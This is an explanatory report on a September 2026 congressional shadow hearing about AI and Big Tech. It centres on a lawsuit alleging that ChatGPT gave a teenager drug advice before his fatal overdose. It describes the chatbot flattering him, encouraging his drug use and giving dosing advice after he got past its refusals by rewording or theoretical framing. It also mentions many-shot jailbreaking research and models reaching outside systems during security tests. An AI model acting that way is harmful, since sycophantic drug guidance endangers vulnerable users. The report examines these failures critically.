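# Pramila Jayapal's September 2026 hearing on Big Tech and surveillance AI

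## What was the hearing, who held it and what power did it have?

In mid-September 2026, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Seattle, hosted a hearing in Washington on artificial intelligence and the largest technology companies. She did so as co-chair of the Monopoly Busters Caucus, a group of House members who want to break up or restrain dominant companies. The witnesses included Leila Turner-Scott, whose 19-year-old son died after taking drug advice from OpenAI's ChatGPT chatbot; Jason Sattizahn, a whistleblower from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the AI industry. Because no House committee called the hearing, it had no subpoena power and produced no official record, and no company had to respond.

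Jayapal combines three complaints that Congress usually handles separately: chatbots that hurt their users, companies that track people for profit, and markets controlled by a few firms. She argues that they are one problem, writing in her Capitol Forum op-ed of 10 October 2026, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate*, that AI risks are connected and come from "underlying market structures, surveillance business models, and profit motives". By then she had also proposed a single remedy, a federal charter that every AI company would need to do business.

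There are few written records of the hearing. Jayapal's office announced it in a press release of 17 September headlined "Jayapal Hosts Hearing on Big Tech and Surveillance AI". Targeted News Service, which redistributes congressional releases, carried it under a Washington dateline. Her office wrote in the past tense, so the hearing took place that day or shortly before. The release gave the subject as the future of AI policy at a time when "Big Tech monopolists aim to take over the industry", and it linked to a video of the full hearing. In the op-ed, Jayapal wrote that the hearing was "in Congress" and called Turner-Scott's testimony heart-breaking. She did not mention Sattizahn, Kak or any colleague who sat with her, and she did not repeat her own opening remarks. Her interviews and writing from the weeks around the hearing are good evidence of what she thinks, but weaker evidence of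 what she said at the hearing.

### The terms

Big Tech means the largest established platform companies, chiefly Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Jayapal's lists vary. In a November 2025 letter on trade rules, she, Maggie Goodlander of New Hampshire and 15 colleagues named all of these except Microsoft (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Goodlander Urge USTR to Revise USMCA Provisions*, 2025). They argued that the four companies had won monopoly power by crushing and buying rivals, by exploiting the data they hold on users, and through network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it and so put newcomers at a large disadvantage. In June 2026 the caucus's co-chairs extended the term to Uber and Lyft in a letter about ride prices (Office of Rep. Chris Deluzio, *Monopoly Busters Caucus Co-Chairs Press Uber and Lyft*, 2026).

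OpenAI doesn't fit neatly under the label "Big Tech". It is a young company without a dominant shop, phone system or social network, and it makes the chatbot at the centre of Turner-Scott's testimony. On 1 October, Jayapal announced her charter plan in her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), where she spoke of "AI corporations and Big Tech" as two groups following the same playbook. Nine days later, in the op-ed, she blamed "a few giant Big Tech companies" for designing the chatbots that drive people like Turner-Scott's son to hurt themselves. The change in wording matters because a rule that breaks up Google or Meta would not automatically change anything at OpenAI.

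Antimonopoly is the view that concentrated corporate power itself causes harm, and that governments should break it up or limit it with structural rules. It is a minority position in American law. Since the late 1970s, courts have mostly asked whether a company's conduct harms consumers through higher prices, lower output or poorer quality. Antimonopolists think this test misses a lot, including the harm a dominant company can do to workers, small suppliers, privacy and politics while its product stays free.

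Commercial surveillance is the collection and use of data about people's behaviour for profit, such as by targeting advertisements, setting prices, building profiles or training AI models. "Surveillance AI", the phrase in the headline of Jayapal's release, means AI that companies build on commercial surveillance or use to carry it out. Neither term covers spying by the state, which Jayapal also objects to. She said in an interview on 11 September, KIRO 7's *Rep. Jayapal on Tariffs, AI, Bite of Seattle Response* (2026), that she was working across party lines on changes to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

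### How an official hearing works

Jayapal's office called the event a hearing, but people in Washington usually call this kind of event a shadow hearing. Members run it like a congressional hearing, with witnesses, opening statements and questions, but without a committee's authority. In June 2005, for example, John Conyers, then the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, held one in a Capitol basement room on the intelligence behind the Iraq war because Republicans controlled the committee and would not take up the subject.

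Under the House's Rule XI, the chair of a committee or subcommittee decides the subject of an official hearing and ordinarily announces the date and place at least a week ahead. Chairs come from the majority party. For comparison, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Your Data, Their Profit* (2026) lists the hour, room (226 in the Dirksen building) and witnesses for a subcommittee hearing on AI and pricing on 4 August 2026. Jayapal sits on the House Judiciary Committee, which handles antitrust law. The roster in one of the committee's printed hearings lists her among the Democratic members and Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, as chair, so the decision to hold a hearing was his.

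As the host of a shadow hearing, Jayapal could invite witnesses and request documents, but she could not compel anyone to comply. Most people who testify before a congressional committee also come by invitation, but the committee can subpoena those who refuse. A subpoena is a legal order to appear or hand over documents, and the committee either votes to issue one or delegates that power to its chair. A person who defies it risks prosecution for contempt of Congress and up to a year in prison. That threat matters most for people who would rather stay away, such as chief executives, and for documents that a company would rather not hand over.

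The chair may also put witnesses under oath, which exposes them to a perjury charge if they lie. Under a separate statute, making false statements in a committee's investigation is a crime even without an oath. Both laws apply only to official proceedings. A witness who misleads the audience at a shadow hearing mostly risks embarrassment, though a company might also take legal action.

If most of a committee's minority members ask, Rule XI entitles them to at least one day of testimony from witnesses they choose. In practice, the two parties tend to settle for a panel on which the minority picks one witness and the majority picks the rest. Kak had already sat on a panel that looks like the product of such a deal, at a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI regulation in May 2025. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, listed four witnesses: Kak, a senior fellow of the free-market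 R Street Institute, a senior vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce and a managing director of the investment firm General Catalyst. The other three had both the motive and the expertise to dispute anything Kak claimed. Members of the two parties also take turns questioning witnesses, usually for five minutes each, so a witness who makes a weak claim has a fair chance of facing a hostile question about it.

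Jayapal's three named witnesses were all critics of the companies, and under the hearing's format, nobody was responsible for testing their claims. This is no reason to think that any of them was wrong, and official hearings also include plenty of grandstanding and very little careful cross-examination. But checking the claims requires court filings, documents and research from outside the hearing.

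Finally, an official hearing leaves a record, and members, including those in the minority, can add letters and articles to it. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* lists several documents that Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, added to the record of a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI in September 2025. One was a letter from the civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference. The government then prints the full record. For example, the record of a 16 September 2025 hearing, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026), has a serial number, J-119-39, and a Government Publishing Office imprint, and a court or a later Congress can cite it. The nearest equivalent for Jayapal's hearing is the video her office posted.

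### What Democrats could do in September 2026

Republicans held both chambers of Congress that month. The effect on AI oversight had become clear five weeks earlier, when House Democrats tried to get the heads of the AI companies to testify. On 10 August Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote to the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. He and his co-signers asked for public hearings on a series of AI security incidents over the previous month, with the chief executives of the largest AI companies testifying under oath. They wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat.

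Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that members of the minority cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. Those steps depended on Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in June, called the meeting productive and spoken of a "light touch" framework for AI. On the day of the letter, he gave no sign of changing course.

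Stanciuc's rule needs a small qualification. A minority member who sits on a committee can move for a subpoena during a meeting, and the motion will pass if enough majority members vote with the minority. That happened in July 2025, when a House Oversight subcommittee voted to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. It is rare, and can happen only at a meeting the majority has already called.

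Democrats were free to send letters. Casar's office sent two more the same day, to AI companies, with 23 questions and a deadline of 24 August; 29 members signed the one to OpenAI. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. A company may well answer such a letter, since ignoring 29 members of Congress looks bad and some of them may later chair committees. But it can also decline, answer only some of the questions or offer general reassurances, without penalty.

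Like the letters, a shadow hearing is a way to apply pressure without power. It adds a public occasion where a mother can tell her story to members of Congress and the host decides what the story is about. I think the host's control matters more for Jayapal's purposes, because the official route was still partly open to her subject.

Republican chairs in the Senate had already held hearings on both halves of the subject. The subcommittee hearing of 4 August 2026 dealt with surveillance pricing, which is the use of data about a customer to set that customer's individual price. On 16 September 2025, the same subcommittee had heard from parents about chatbots and self-harm. Each hearing covered only its own issue, an approach Jayapal objects to. Her office argued in October that handling privacy, children's safety and market concentration separately lets lobbyists divide the people the companies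 have harmed and stall one bill at a time.

Democrats have since won both chambers in the November midterm elections. They will gain the power to subpoena when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Until then, the September hearing only shows what Jayapal would like Congress to investigate.

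### Jayapal and the Monopoly Busters Caucus

Jayapal represents Washington's 7th district, which includes most of Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Microsoft is based nearby in Redmond. She told KIRO 7 that "60% of my constituents work for these companies" and that they want regulation too. The figure is her own and hard to take literally, since a congressional district has around 750,000 people, many of them children or retired. But the industry she is attacking does employ a great many of her voters.

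A congressional caucus is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest. It can publish letters and host events, but it has no legislative powers. The Monopoly Busters Caucus has four Democratic co-chairs: Jayapal, Chris Deluzio of Pennsylvania, Pat Ryan of New York and Angie Craig of Minnesota. Jayapal helped found the caucus, which was active by September 2025.

Much of its early work consisted of protests at court rulings. In September 2025 the chairs called the penalties in the Google search case a slap on the wrist and urged the Justice Department and 49 states to appeal, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal (2025). Two months later a judge rejected the government's monopoly case against Meta. The chairs' response, also from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal (2025), reads like an early version of the September 2026 argument. They blamed Meta's dominance for privacy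 failures, damage to teenagers' mental health and advertising based on surveillance, and concluded that antitrust law was "stuck in a pre-internet age". That belief and the two rulings gave them a clear reason to turn to legislation.

The caucus also works on issues other than technology. In January 2026 Jayapal hosted an event in Seattle on mergers and grocery prices with three other House members and the state's governor, which her office called a "field hearing" (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal Hosts Field Hearing on Corporate Consolidation, Rising Food Prices*, 2026). In committee usage a field hearing is an official hearing outside Washington. Jayapal had no more power to convene one in January than in September, so her office was already using the word "hearing" for unofficial events. That summer the caucus turned to subjects closer to that of the AI event, with the letter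 to Uber and Lyft in June and a statement in August on a settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Monopoly Busters Caucus Chairs*, 2026).

### The month and the coverage

AI was already dominating technology policy in the month of the hearing, mostly for other reasons. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over whether to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Early in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached real outside systems during a security test, and other companies made similar disclosures later that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry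 to slow down, and Altman agreed. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Jayapal told KIRO 7 on 11 September that Congress should heed the engineers' warnings. The engineers were mainly worried about people losing control of AI, while her hearing was about who owns it and how they make money. Her October op-ed combined the two concerns, listing AI agents that "go rogue and hack systems" among the products of the same few companies.

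The hearing appears to have received little press coverage, and that coverage focused on one witness, Turner-Scott. On 18 September the Indian broadcaster NDTV ran *ChatGPT, A Deadly Drug Mix, The Death Of A Teen* (2026), with a summary about a mother asking Congress who is responsible when a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice. The same day the Malayalam-language Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported the death and the family's accusations against OpenAI. Its English summary describes Turner-Scott as testifying "in the US Congress", which is a fair description of the place, though a reader would naturally assume it meant a committee.

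Like Jayapal's hearing, the Senate's September 2025 hearing on chatbots relied on testimony from bereaved parents. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called it the first major hearing by US lawmakers on chatbot safety, and it reached a national television audience through reports such as CBS News' *Parents of teens who died by suicide after AI chatbot interactions testify*. Official standing probably explains some of the difference in coverage. Novelty may explain as much, because by September 2026 a parent's account of a death after conversations with ChatGPT was no longer new to Congress or to reporters. NDTV's and Mathrubhumi's summaries of Jayapal's hearing concern a young man, a chatbot and who should answer for its advice. Both omit the hearing's less familiar claim, that such a death has something to do with monopoly.

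## What did Leila Turner-Scott say happened to her son, and what is established?

The main written account of Leila Turner-Scott's testimony is two sentences from NDTV. According to NDTV, she said her son, Sam Nelson, trusted ChatGPT like a friend and died from an overdose that the chatbot had called safe. She also asked Congress who is responsible, but the account doesn't mention any bill, rule or investigation that she wanted.

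She had been more specific before the hearing. When she and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI in May 2026, their lawyers published a statement, Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. In it, she said she wanted all families to know the dangers of ChatGPT and assurances that OpenAI took its responsibility for safe products seriously. The same week, she called the chatbot's answers "deadly medical advice" in ABC15's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice*. She may have repeated some of this in September, but her earlier statements can't show what she told the hearing.

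The word "safe" in NDTV's summary needs checking, because Sam's conversations with ChatGPT contain warnings as well as advice.

### What the chat logs and toxicology report show

Turner-Scott found the last conversation about three weeks after Sam died, when she opened his computer to look for his friends' contact details. She gave his chat logs to the San Francisco news site SFGATE, which first reported the story in January 2026. Its reporters reviewed 18 months of conversations for *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026). The parents' 57-page legal complaint reproduces further dated screenshots, which the marketing trade site PPC Land describes in *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026).

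On 19 November 2023 Sam, then 18, asked ChatGPT how much kratom would give him a strong high. Kratom is a plant product sold widely in the US, and some people there use it as a painkiller. He explained that he didn't want to overdose and couldn't find much information online. ChatGPT refused to answer and directed him to a health professional. Sam replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, then closed the tab.

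A screenshot in the complaint shows ChatGPT still refusing to answer questions about recreational drugs on 9 April 2024. On 13 May OpenAI released a new model, GPT-4o. By 3 June ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user for later conversations, had recorded that Sam had a problem with several drugs. A screenshot from 1 December shows ChatGPT listing the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another.

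ChatGPT still sometimes refused to answer, but Sam had learned to get past the refusals. SFGATE found that he often presented his questions as theoretical, and at other times ordered the chatbot to answer. On 3 February 2025 he asked about combining a large dose of the anti-anxiety drug Xanax with cannabis. ChatGPT replied that this was unsafe. After a short exchange he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", and ChatGPT gave him specific advice on combining the two.

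ChatGPT's tone had changed as well. During one conversation, Sam took a large amount of cough syrup and kept writing to ChatGPT for nearly ten hours. ChatGPT suggested music, encouraged him to "keep texting away", and later praised his plan to take more next time.

On 17 May 2025 a friend apparently used Sam's account to report that he had taken an enormous number of Xanax tablets. ChatGPT first called this a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours its answers became steadily more accommodating. It advised him on getting a stronger effect from less of the drug, and said that Xanax could reduce nausea from kratom. Sam then seems to have mixed the two. When he asked whether the mixture could blur his vision, he added that he didn't want to hear about the dangers. ChatGPT mentioned depression of the central nervous system, the slowing of brain activity that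 can stop a person's breathing, but also reassured him that the blurring was normal and probably temporary.

Sam told his mother that month that he was struggling with alcohol. On 30 May they went to a clinic, where he had a health screening and got a number to call for a psychiatrist's appointment. That night he stayed up playing video games.

Shortly after midnight he told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom. At 12:21 a.m. he asked whether a little Xanax would help with the nausea. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and that he should take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants, such as alcohol. It still suggested an amount and told him to lie down. It offered more help if he still felt sick after an hour, possibly by adding an over-the-counter antihistamine.

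His mother found him not breathing at about 1:45 that afternoon, and paramedics couldn't revive him. The toxicology report attributed his death to a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which probably slowed his nervous system until he suffocated. His blood alcohol level was 0.125%, about one and a half times the legal limit for driving in California. He had asked about 7-OH, a much stronger relative of kratom, at the start of the conversation, so SFGATE raised the possibility that he had taken it too. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* describes the death as an accidental overdose, as do the family's lawyers.

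So there is good evidence for what ChatGPT wrote and for which drugs killed Sam. The toxicology report can't establish why he took them.

### What the lawsuit alleges

The parents' main allegation is that OpenAI knowingly weakened its safeguards when it released GPT-4o. They rely partly on the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, under the Model Spec, the model was supposed to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use, and to avoid sounding judgmental or preachy. The parents argue that this led the chatbot to answer drug questions it had previously refused.

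The timing fits the parents' claim, since the last refusal that PPC Land dates came five weeks before the release and the advice came after it. But when OpenAI first published the Model Spec in May 2024, it said that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it drew on guidance already used in training. The parents will therefore need internal records to show which instructions shaped GPT-4o. GPT-4o's first answer in the February 2025 conversation was still a warning, so the logs fit a claim that OpenAI weakened the safeguards better than a claim that it removed them altogether.

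The complaint also alleges that Sam Altman personally brought the launch forward to beat a Google announcement by a day, cut months of planned safety testing to about a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. If that is true, it supports a claim of carelessness, but the parents would still have to show that longer testing would have caught this particular failure, which emerged over months of use by one person.

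They identify five harmful design features: stored memory, a human-like manner, sycophancy (a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or safety), a limit on how much earlier conversation the model could take into account, and encouragement to keep chatting. The complaint's graphs show Sam's messages rising from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month, or around 45 a day, before he died. The increase shows how heavily he relied on ChatGPT. It doesn't show whether the chatbot increased his drug use or his drug use gave him more to ask about, and both could easily be true.

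### Where the accounts conflict

The most important conflict is over what warning ChatGPT gave Sam. Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, said in the May press release that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports a narrower claim from the complaint, that the chatbot noted that mixing kratom and Xanax could be risky but never told Sam it could be deadly.

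Even the narrower version is hard to reconcile with another passage in the complaint. Earlier in the same conversation, ChatGPT had written that mixing sedatives to reach a drowsy, nodding state is "how people stop breathing". That may have been a general remark and not a warning about the exact drugs Sam had taken, but most readers would understand that it meant death. ChatGPT described the danger and then helped him do something very similar. That contradiction, which the complaint also points out, is a better argument for the parents.

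NDTV's word "safe" therefore oversimplifies the last conversation. It is a more accurate description of the reassurance about blurred vision two weeks earlier, and of the way the chatbot repeatedly told Sam that his plans were sensible.

The lawyers also call the final dosage advice "unprompted", but Sam had brought up Xanax himself and asked about small amounts. At most, ChatGPT gave a figure he hadn't asked for.

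It is also unclear what symptoms he reported on the night he died. PPC Land's summary says that his blurred vision and hiccups, a possible sign of shallow breathing, got worse that night and that ChatGPT failed to recommend medical help. SFGATE describes the blurred vision as part of the 17 May conversation. The full log should settle this, which matters because a chatbot has much more reason to tell a user to call an ambulance if the user reports failing breathing than if the user asks about nausea.

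Other differences are small. SFGATE dates the first drug question to November 2023, while PPC Land's account of the complaint starts the pattern in January 2024. SFGATE has Sam finishing his second year at the University of California, Merced, and PPC Land has him finishing his first. They also differ by a factor of a thousand on how much kratom he reported taking on the last night, because SFGATE gives the amount in grams and PPC Land in milligrams. Grams makes more sense, since ChatGPT called the amount excessive.

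### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI declined to answer SFGATE's detailed questions on the record in January. A spokesperson, Kayla Wood, called the death heartbreaking and said the company's thoughts were with the family. She said OpenAI designs its models to respond to sensitive questions with care, by giving factual information, refusing harmful requests or handling them safely, and encouraging people to seek real-world support. She added that the company was still improving how the models recognise distress, with guidance from clinicians and health experts.

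After the parents sued, OpenAI repeated its condolences. A spokesperson said that "these interactions" had involved an older version of ChatGPT that the company had since withdrawn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In the fullest version of the statement, in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that the company had continued to strengthen its responses in sensitive and acute situations with input from mental health experts. It said that today's safeguards are meant to identify distress, handle harmful requests safely and guide people to real-world help, and that it continues this work in close consultation with clinicians.

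OpenAI did not deny that the conversations took place, and by referring to "these interactions" it seems to accept that they did. It also did not defend the advice or explain why its safeguards had failed. The point about the old version matters to people using ChatGPT now, but it does not answer a claim about what happened in 2025. OpenAI kept a version of GPT-4o available to paying users until February 2026, more than eight months after Sam died.

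California courts generally won't accept a company's later improvements as proof that it was negligent, but since a 1974 ruling they have let plaintiffs use them as evidence in strict liability cases, where the question is whether the product was defective.

### The legal claims and where the suit stands

The parents filed *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 May 2026 against several OpenAI companies and Altman. Four of their nine claims concern product liability or closely related negligence. In two of these, they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively, and in the other two, that it failed to warn users. Strict liability would make the company pay for a defective product without the proof of carelessness that negligence requires.

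The parents also accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, breaking California's unfair competition law and causing a wrongful death. They bring a separate claim against Altman over his role in safety, and a "survival" claim, one Sam could have brought himself had he lived.

They want compensatory and punitive damages, and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. It would have to refuse questions about illegal drugs, end conversations automatically during medical crises and carry fuller safety warnings. OpenAI would also have to suspend ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026, until independent experts certified it as safe.

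A court would have to settle several legal questions before reaching the facts of Sam's death. OpenAI has argued in other cases that product liability law should not apply to ChatGPT at all. Vincent Joralemon, who directs a life sciences law centre at Berkeley, told SFGATE in January 2026 that courts were increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products and let such claims proceed. But he said nobody had yet won a "clean plaintiff victory" against an AI company for harming its customers.

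The parents cite two California laws that took effect that same month. One stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The other bans AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Sam's conversations ended seven months before the laws took effect, so OpenAI has an obvious argument that the second can't apply to them. The first still lets a defendant dispute causation and argue that others share the fault, and OpenAI will probably focus mainly on those defenses.

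Other families had sued before Turner-Scott. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued in February, Judge Stephen Murphy found that twelve ChatGPT cases were complex and suitable for joint management. He recommended San Francisco as the site and paused the cases until a coordinating trial judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination, while two of the plaintiffs opposed it. Turner-Scott sued three months later, so her case was not among the twelve. It would be a natural addition because it makes similar claims about the same product in the same city, and four of the twelve had joined after the original request.

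Tech Justice Law listed her case as active in May, and no ruling on her claims has been reported since. Families were still fighting related cases in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. By then, eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

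### Did the advice cause his death?

Under California law, the parents must show that ChatGPT's defects or OpenAI's carelessness were a "substantial factor" in Sam's death, meaning that they contributed in more than a trivial way. They don't have to be the only cause or the main one, but if Sam would have died in the same way without them, the claim ordinarily fails. Otherwise, his own choices don't automatically defeat the case, though a jury can assign him part of the fault and reduce the damages. Turner-Scott told SFGATE that taking the drugs was his choice, but argued that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him a false sense of security.

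If the parents rely only on the last conversation, they can point to advice that closely matches what killed him. ChatGPT suggested adding Xanax to kratom, and both were in his blood. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never recommend any amount of another depressant to someone using kratom.

But the alcohol is a serious problem for this version of the claim. ChatGPT had told Sam to take Xanax only if he hadn't been drinking, and Futurism reports that he had. There is also no public evidence of exactly when he took the Xanax or how much he took. If he took it before he asked, or took far more than ChatGPT suggested, the final reply may have made little difference.

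The parents' best response is that the condition was a poor safeguard for Sam. Smolin said that AI doesn't ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. ChatGPT's memory already contained a note about Sam's drug problem. A doctor who knew about it would have asked whether he had been drinking, and wouldn't have left a nauseated teenager to apply the condition himself at half past midnight.

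A broader version of the claim, covering the whole 18 months, is a more convincing account of how a chatbot might contribute to a death. According to the complaint, as reported in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026), Sam thought that a chatbot able to draw on the whole internet "had to be right", and he said so to his mother. His last question also repeated an idea that ChatGPT had given him on 17 May, that Xanax could settle nausea from kratom. He may have got the idea from ChatGPT, although he could also have read it elsewhere.

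The broader claim is also harder to prove. Sam was using drugs heavily to cope with anxiety and depression. He had a supply of Xanax that no one says came from ChatGPT, and he would have found answers to many of his questions on drug forums such as those on Reddit. OpenAI can plausibly argue that he would have kept taking drugs whatever its chatbot wrote.

The existence of forums doesn't settle the matter, though, because a forum post can't remember a reader's habits, respond to his symptoms within seconds or tell him that he is doing well. ChatGPT's answers should also be compared with what a reasonably safe version would have written, rather than with no answers at all. A safer answer might have included urgent advice to wake his mother.

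That last possibility probably gives the parents their strongest argument. More than 13 hours passed between Sam's question and his mother opening the door. She lived in the same house, and he had gone to a clinic with her the day before, so he was at least somewhat willing to accept help. However, ChatGPT had urged him to get emergency help on 17 May, and questions about drugs continued from his account for hours. That good warning did not change his behaviour, though the chatbot's later replies undercut it.

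In a Florida case over a university shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger to Sam, because he had typed out what he was taking and what he was afraid of.

Based on the public evidence, ChatGPT probably contributed to how Sam used drugs and may well have contributed to his death. It is much less clear whether he would have survived with a safer chatbot. The full log of the final night and any evidence of when he took each drug would help most.

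### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In an August 2025 blog post quoted by SFGATE, OpenAI acknowledged that some of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. This can happen because a chatbot bases each reply on the text in its context window, which holds the company's instructions, any stored facts about the user and as much of the conversation as fits. Safety training makes the model more likely to refuse when that text contains a dangerous request, but it doesn't give the model a fixed rule to follow.

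As a conversation grows, the earlier exchanges make up more of the text. If they consist of dozens of friendly answers about drugs, another friendly answer becomes the natural continuation. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic demonstrated an extreme form of this by filling a model's context window with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The more exchanges they included, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question itself.

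The model may also lose access to its own earlier warnings and refusals when a conversation outgrows its context window. The parents allege that this happened to Sam because OpenAI gave GPT-4o too small a window. They also say that its memory carried information about his drug use from one conversation to the next. These claims are compatible, because a short stored note about his habits could remain after the warnings were lost. SFGATE found that his memory store was full by the time he died. In principle, the same notes could have made ChatGPT more careful if OpenAI had trained it to use them that way.

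The conversation of 17 May looks like a clear example of this kind of drift, since it began with an emergency warning and ended with reassurance. In the February exchange about Xanax and cannabis, however, the advice changed after a few messages because Sam replaced one phrase. Long conversations therefore explain only some of the failures, and a company that fixed the drift would still have to deal with users who reword their questions.

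Refusing every drug question, as the parents want, would deal with both weaknesses if it worked, but it would also have a drawback. ChatGPT's first refusal in 2023 gave Sam no safety information, and he left the conversation still intending to take the drug. Many drug counsellors would rather give such a person accurate warnings than turn him away. ChatGPT's later answers were flawed because they mixed those warnings with encouragement and personal dosing plans.

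### How chatbots perform in tests

The published test closest to Sam's situation came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in August 2025. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They then sent 60 prompts on these subjects to OpenAI's model repeatedly, collected 1,200 responses and judged 53% of them harmful. The 53% covers all three subjects, so it isn't a failure rate for drug questions. The group chose the prompts and graded the answers itself, and it is hardly neutral, since its head, Imran Ahmed, told SFGATE that ChatGPT's last replies to Sam were "insane".

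GPT-4o also did poorly in OpenAI's own testing, scoring 32% on realistic health conversations and 0% on a harder set, according to SFGATE. These scores come from HealthBench, a test of 5,000 conversations that OpenAI built with 262 doctors. The doctors wrote criteria for each conversation, and a reply gains points for meeting them and loses points for harmful or mistaken content. A score of 32% means the model earned about a third of the available points, not that two-thirds of its answers were dangerous. A newer model still scored below 70% on the realistic conversations in August 2025.

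The parents' complaint cites a more recent test of whether OpenAI's technology recognises medical emergencies. Researchers collected 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine. PPC Land reports that the system missed the urgency in more than half of the emergencies, including cases of respiratory failure. Respiratory failure is close to what killed Sam, but the cases described patients with medical complaints, and the test didn't cover how a chatbot answers someone who wants to get high.

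All three tests also relied mainly on prepared prompts or cases, so a model could do well on them and still give in after ten hours with a persistent user, as ChatGPT did with Sam on 17 May.

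## What did Jason Sattizahn's experience at Meta add?

Jason Sattizahn's remarks at the September 2026 hearing are on the video that Jayapal's office posted, but there is no good written evidence of what he said about AI, or whether he discussed chatbots at all. The press coverage was about Turner-Scott, and the opening of the office's press release, as Targeted News Service carried it, doesn't quote him.

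His earlier evidence about Meta is much better documented. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 and to a New Mexico court in February 2026, where Meta's lawyers cross-examined him. Most of what he knows first-hand concerns virtual reality (VR). It is relevant to AI only through the more general argument that a company controlling the research on its own products can stop the public from learning that they are dangerous.

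### The 2025 disclosure

Sattizahn has a doctorate in neuroscience and worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024. He studied how people used its products, including its VR headsets. Someone wearing a headset can talk to strangers in a shared virtual room, and a parent in the same house may hear only one side of the conversation.

On 14 May 2025, he and five colleagues sent Congress a disclosure about the headsets, Meta's augmented-reality glasses, Instagram and Facebook. It contained many internal documents, as well as statements from two of the colleagues, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, who still worked at Meta and used the pseudonyms "Charlie" and "Delta". Their lawyers later described the disclosure in a letter that Grassley (2026), the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, attached to his own letter to Meta.

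The accusations went well beyond VR. *From Nvidia to KOSA* (2025), an issue of the policy newsletter Franklin Square Tech Weekly, summarised them on the eve of the Senate hearing. Meta had allegedly deleted or manipulated research showing widespread grooming, sexual harassment and violence in VR, on its Marketplace shopping service and on its dating service. Its leaders had allegedly blocked projects such as age verification and misled shareholders, Congress and the public.

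### What he told the Senate, and Meta's replies

On 9 September 2025 Sattizahn and another former researcher, Cayce Savage, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's privacy and technology subcommittee. Sattizahn said that his team had found children in Germany facing demands for sex acts and nude photographs in VR, and that Meta had ordered the researchers to erase the evidence.

The Washington Post had described one such case the day before. In April 2023 Sattizahn and a colleague interviewed a German mother who said she didn't let her sons talk to strangers on their headset. Her teenage son interrupted to say that he often met strangers there, and that adults had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Both researchers told the Post that the recording and all written records of the boy's comments were deleted on their boss's orders. Meta's internal report on the research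 mentioned German families' fears of grooming but left out the boy's account.

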